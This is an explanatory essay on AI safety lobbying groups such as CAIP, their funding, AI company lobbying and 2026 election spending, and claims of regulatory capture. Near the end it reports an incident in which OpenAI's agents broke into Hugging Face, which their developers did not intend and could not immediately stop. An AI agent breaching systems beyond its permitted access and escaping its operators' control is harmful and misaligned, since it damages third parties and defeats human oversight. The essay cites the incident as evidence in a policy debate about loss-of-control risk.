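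Neither man said that lobbyists had changed his mind, and Senator Todd Young offered a different explanation, that people grow more comfortable with AI models as they learn about them. Still, the story makes it hard to believe that the safety groups had captured Congress. It also covers the industry money that Bordelon left out in February, and it portrays the safety groups as the losing side.

### CAIP runs out of money

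CAIP's finances bear directly on whether "well-funded" is accurate. When Green-Lowe made his public appeal in May 2025, the group had about $150,000 in cash and needed at least $133,000 a month. It could pay its ten employees until the end of May. Nearly all of the budget went to salaries and health insurance, and Green-Lowe wrote that the salaries were well below the market rate.

CAIP's minimum budget of $1.6 million a year was roughly five times what it reported spending on lobbying. The rest paid for work such as briefings, policy papers and organizing students. Companies' lobbying reports also leave out much of their public relations work, so the official figures understate what both sides spend on persuasion.

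CAIP's income had fallen by more than half since 2024. Besides Open Philanthropy, it had applied without success to Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others that support work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also gave nothing, despite its link to CAIP's board. Green-Lowe said none of them had offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

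It is hard to say how much CAIP had achieved. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power. He would not name the offices, and none of the bills passed. CAIP was also the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. This record suggests that CAIP had decent access but very little effect on the law, though Congress was passing few bills of any kind.

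After CAIP closed, Tristan Williams, a research fellow there, said people who knew the funders had told him that the group's own shortcomings explained more of its trouble than he had thought. The most serious was probably hiring too fast. Some employees were wrong for their jobs, and the group lacked important skills, including technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early.

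Williams also blamed the funders, who in his view set the bar for advocacy too high. He estimated that less than 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety, or about $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy of the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do. He called this estimate very rough and thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. He was arguing for more such funding, so he had a reason to stress how little there was. But even at his upper limit, 85 percent of the money went to research and other work. Critics were right that the movement had a great deal of money, but CAIP got very little of it.

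Some of CAIP's supporters suspected that press coverage such as Politico's had frightened donors. The timing makes this less likely, because in 2024, when the story appeared, CAIP could raise a year's salary for a new employee with about an hour's work. Donors may have become nervous later, but Green-Lowe did not report press coverage as a reason for their refusals.

### Company lobbying since CAIP closed

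By 2026, major AI companies were spending far more than $100,000 a quarter on lobbying. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million in the first quarter.

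Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter. That was seven times its total for all of 2023 and more than 26 times what CAIP reported for its last full quarter. OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. Meta still spent far more than any of the three, at $5.99 million.

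Spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. POGO must be counting more than Stan did, since Stan's second-quarter figures for the three add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may be including reports from outside firms the companies hire. By its count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

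In February 2024 one could argue that the safety groups were spending on the same scale as the leading AI developers, but that is no longer plausible for lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the gap when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The 2026 elections show that some of the money supports regulation.

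### Election money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's largest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and wants stronger safeguards.

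Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group connected to the Public First network, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The two gifts would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for 25 years. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, so the gifts don't belong in a count of campaign spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

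This makes some of the biggest totals misleading. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies and a few leading individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups tied to the industry before the midterms. That figure combines money from OpenAI's and Anthropic's circles, though much of it went to groups that opposed each other. It also counts donations, which far exceeded what the super PACs spent on candidates.

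AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. About $170 million of that was crypto money, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with Stan's figure.

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents in the race that mattered most to both. That race is an exception to the old defense that industry always spends far more, but Public First's network has an AI company behind it and is hardly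 comparable to CAIP, with its ten employees.

Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks then pulled back. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI.

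Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when voting ended, enough to run CAIP for about 12 years.

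## Whether the groups' proposals served the leading AI companies

Even a group with little money could help the biggest AI companies by persuading Congress to adopt rules that shut out their competitors. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions are required, so a good law that companies lobbied for is not capture. The influence can be indirect, through academics, think tanks or the press, and the theory that the safety groups contributed to capture depends on an indirect route. It requires that AI companies influenced the groups, that the groups' proposals favored large firms, and that the resulting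 policy would harm the public.

Congress never passed CAIP's bill, so the groups at most attempted regulatory capture. Their proposals are still worth examining because Congress could return to them.

The critics were drawing on a theory that dates to the economist George Stigler in 1971, that established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because newcomers can't meet them. Most of the 17 AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried instead that industry would get weak rules or none. Most also thought that regulatory capture had not yet happened in the United States. The sample was small, and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. But the interviews took place in the same weeks as Politico's story, and they suggest that the critics were describing the less likely danger.

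### The donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led that round, according to *Neuron Makers*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Bordelon found more connections to the leading AI companies in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. RAND's Jason Matheny had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In 2016, OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

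Levine, responding for Open Philanthropy, said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. His fortune was then about $19 billion, and Anthropic's entire 2021 funding round would have been less than 1 percent of it, so greed is a poor explanation for what he funded in 2023.

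These ties show that the donors had influence at the companies. They are much weaker evidence that the companies influenced CAIP or the CAIS Action Fund, and nothing known about the groups' proposals suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic wrote them. Friendship and shared beliefs could still have made the donors too trusting of companies they had helped to start. This is a greater concern with Tallinn than with Moskovitz, because Tallinn paid for the lobbying.

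By one unconfirmed account, several lobbyists from a single firm worked for both OpenAI and the CAIS Action Fund in 2024. Outside lobbyists usually have many clients, some with opposing aims, so the overlap would not mean much even if true. Karnofsky and the researcher Joe Carlsmith both left the funder, Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic. Carlsmith described his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

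### What the Anthropic shares may be worth now

The financial tie is probably much bigger in 2026. Bass (2026) claimed, in an X post he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures. Bass valued the shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion in September 2026.

That figure is unconfirmed but not absurd. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives the foundation's total assets as $7.94 billion in June 2024 and its spending that year as $377 million. If Bass is right, the Anthropic shares alone are now worth about as much as all the foundation's assets in June 2024, and could pay for 20 years of grants at the 2024 rate.

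Moving the shares to a foundation would be consistent with Moskovitz's promise, since he could no longer spend the gains on himself. But it would also give every organization that relies on Good Ventures a reason to hope that Anthropic does well, and the promise addresses only his own conflict of interest, not theirs.

Bass went much further, arguing that Anthropic's rising value pays for groups that frighten the public about AI, and that this fear in turn helps the company. He also claimed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is effectively on Anthropic's payroll. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. That policy rules out direct payments from Anthropic, but it does not fully answer the concern about donors who own AI shares.

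The concern will grow if Anthropic's staff give as much as people expect. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the seven founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Much of this money has yet to reach any charity because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

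Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), discussed an estimate that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on their market value. Anthropic's first days of trading show how unstable that would be. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day and that its value fell toward $1 trillion in little more than a week.

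So far the money has not made the AI safety movement friendly to Anthropic. Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public.

Donors can also protect a company less visibly, by not funding the groups that would hurt it most, and this is harder to rule out. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder can have other reasons to turn down a protest group, and CAIP also failed to get money from Coefficient Giving. Still, Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, expected Anthropic's employees to favor research and testing over campaigns to stop AI development.

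### Whom the rules would have burdened

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told Bordelon in 2023 that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench "existing monopolies". Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would create costs only for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give an advantage to startups building less dangerous systems, which the rules would not cover.

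Levine and Raji were talking about different kinds of small companies. Green-Lowe said CAIP wanted to regulate only the most advanced general-purpose systems and chips. A startup making a medical chatbot would probably never have needed an audit, as Levine said. A startup training a model to compete with OpenAI's would have needed one, and Raji was right that this would be an extra obstacle.

For a startup, delay is a more serious problem than the cost of an audit. Green-Lowe had in mind models that cost around a billion dollars, and a company that can raise that much can presumably pay an auditor. But if the government blocked a release over a poor audit, a startup with one product would suffer far more from a six-month delay than Google would.

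The shift to private auditors seems to have changed who did most of the checking more than whether developers needed approval, since Green-Lowe still wrote of companies having "a permit to deploy" their AI after the 2025 revision. The shift also gave industry a new way to gain influence, because auditors who depend on AI companies for work may go easy on them, even with the government checking the audits. Green-Lowe argued that the voluntary testers of the time were in a weaker position because companies could refuse them full access or not hire them at all.

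The bill's liability rules are the best evidence that CAIP was not trying to please the leading companies. They included joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of the parties responsible. If a small company's plug-in and a large company's model together caused a disaster, and the small company couldn't pay, the large one would owe the full amount. The federal government could also sue over major security risks. Groups of people could sue after an AI disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. That threshold would have spared developers many private lawsuits, but the richest firms would still have carried most of the risk.

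CAIP also wanted the largest data centers to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. It wanted the government to know enough to order a pause in AI development, though it did not ask for one. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose giving the government that knowledge.

However, a person can favor large companies without wanting to enrich them. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico for *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a late 2023 story, that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" are safer. They were therefore in no hurry to make the industry less concentrated. This version of the capture theory is more believable because it doesn't require anyone to be lying about extinction, though a startup that can't get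 a permit is harmed even if the regulator means well.

The same story describes a campaign against open-source AI, models that anyone can download and change. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict it. Restricting it would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, and helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that sell access to theirs. This proposal fits the critics' theory better than the audits CAIP proposed.

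### What the companies asked for

Leaders of the leading AI companies disagreed about licensing, though one would expect them to want it if it mainly protected their companies. Altman asked Congress for it in 2023, but that June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's objection.

The two companies may have been less divided in private. Time reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tended to favor "very permissive or voluntary regulations" in closed meetings, according to a passage the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) quoted in May 2024. CAIS had a reason to quote this, since it made safety groups look independent of the companies. But the report is consistent with what the 17 experts feared, and IBM, Meta and Nvidia were openly fighting strict rules at the time.

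California's SB 1047 is a better test because companies had to take a position on an actual bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and the CAIS Action Fund was an official co-sponsor, meaning an outside group that promotes a bill. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the model down.

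OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made several of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. Green-Lowe recalled that members of Congress from California pressed Governor Gavin Newsom over the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest models.

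This is strong evidence against the original charge. Three of the biggest AI developers opposed a bill that a safety group had helped promote and that did not apply to small developers. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, so its opposition doesn't prove it would have opposed a national license. Anthropic did influence the bill, but the changes weakened it. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred, so any regulatory capture would have been the kind that produces too little regulation.

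### Anthropic's own political money

In 2024, critics had to trace AI companies' influence on these groups through donors who also owned shares in AI companies. Anthropic has since given money directly to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, so an AI company now clearly has some influence on that group. It is still unclear whether Anthropic wants rules that serve the public.

According to *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026), an Anthropic super PAC spent over $1.6 million in North Carolina to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam. Allam, unlike Foushee, wanted a federal ban on new AI data centers. The super PAC's advertisements never mentioned AI. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, which backed Allam. It is also possible to support safety rules while opposing a ban on data centers, but the race shows that "pro-regulation" money can work against the candidate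 who would restrict the industry more.

A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than another proposal, the Frontier Act. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies have obvious reasons to prefer one national standard to many state ones, and the public may prefer one too if it is good. But if Congress replaced tougher state laws with a weak national one at Anthropic's request, critics would have their first clear case of regulatory capture.

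According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund and will use none of that equity for lobbying or political giving. The promise covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic can still pay for political activity in other ways.

### Whether talk of extinction crowded out other harms

Among the critics, Raji and Venkatasubramanian also feared that Congress would spend its time on extinction risks instead of bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Hiday, speaking for RAND, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress was different, because it gives technology so little attention that advocates get "one shot".

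Some evidence supports the critics. Lieu told Politico that very few of the tech-funded groups asked him to do anything about bias in facial recognition. Samuel Hammond, an ally of the movement, said Washington should deal with present and future risks together, but in the same interview called questions about racial bias in facial recognition "a major distraction". CAIP held panels on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, partly to meet congressional staff it could then warn about catastrophe.

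It is harder to show that Congress was distracted. Green-Lowe complained that Congress's two main reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger. Most of the bills under discussion concerned voluntary standards, export controls or subsidies. Congress did little about either bias or extinction, and Green-Lowe blamed wars, elections and congressional leadership fights for much of the delay.

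Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people, reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that fear of one danger drives out fear of another. It is weaker evidence about a Senate office where one overworked aide has time to prepare only one AI bill.

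The complaint also rested on a belief that the long-term dangers were imaginary. In 2023, Venkatasubramanian called them "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were and how anyone could know. The "science fiction" label has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which their developers had not intended and could not immediately stop. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the breach, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start. Berger told Smith that his colleagues had predicted such events many years earlier.

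He has an interest in saying so, and a break-in is far less serious than human extinction. Venkatasubramanian's question about likelihood is still a good one. But a lawmaker who worries about losing control of AI agents can now cite an actual incident, as critics of facial recognition could in 2023.
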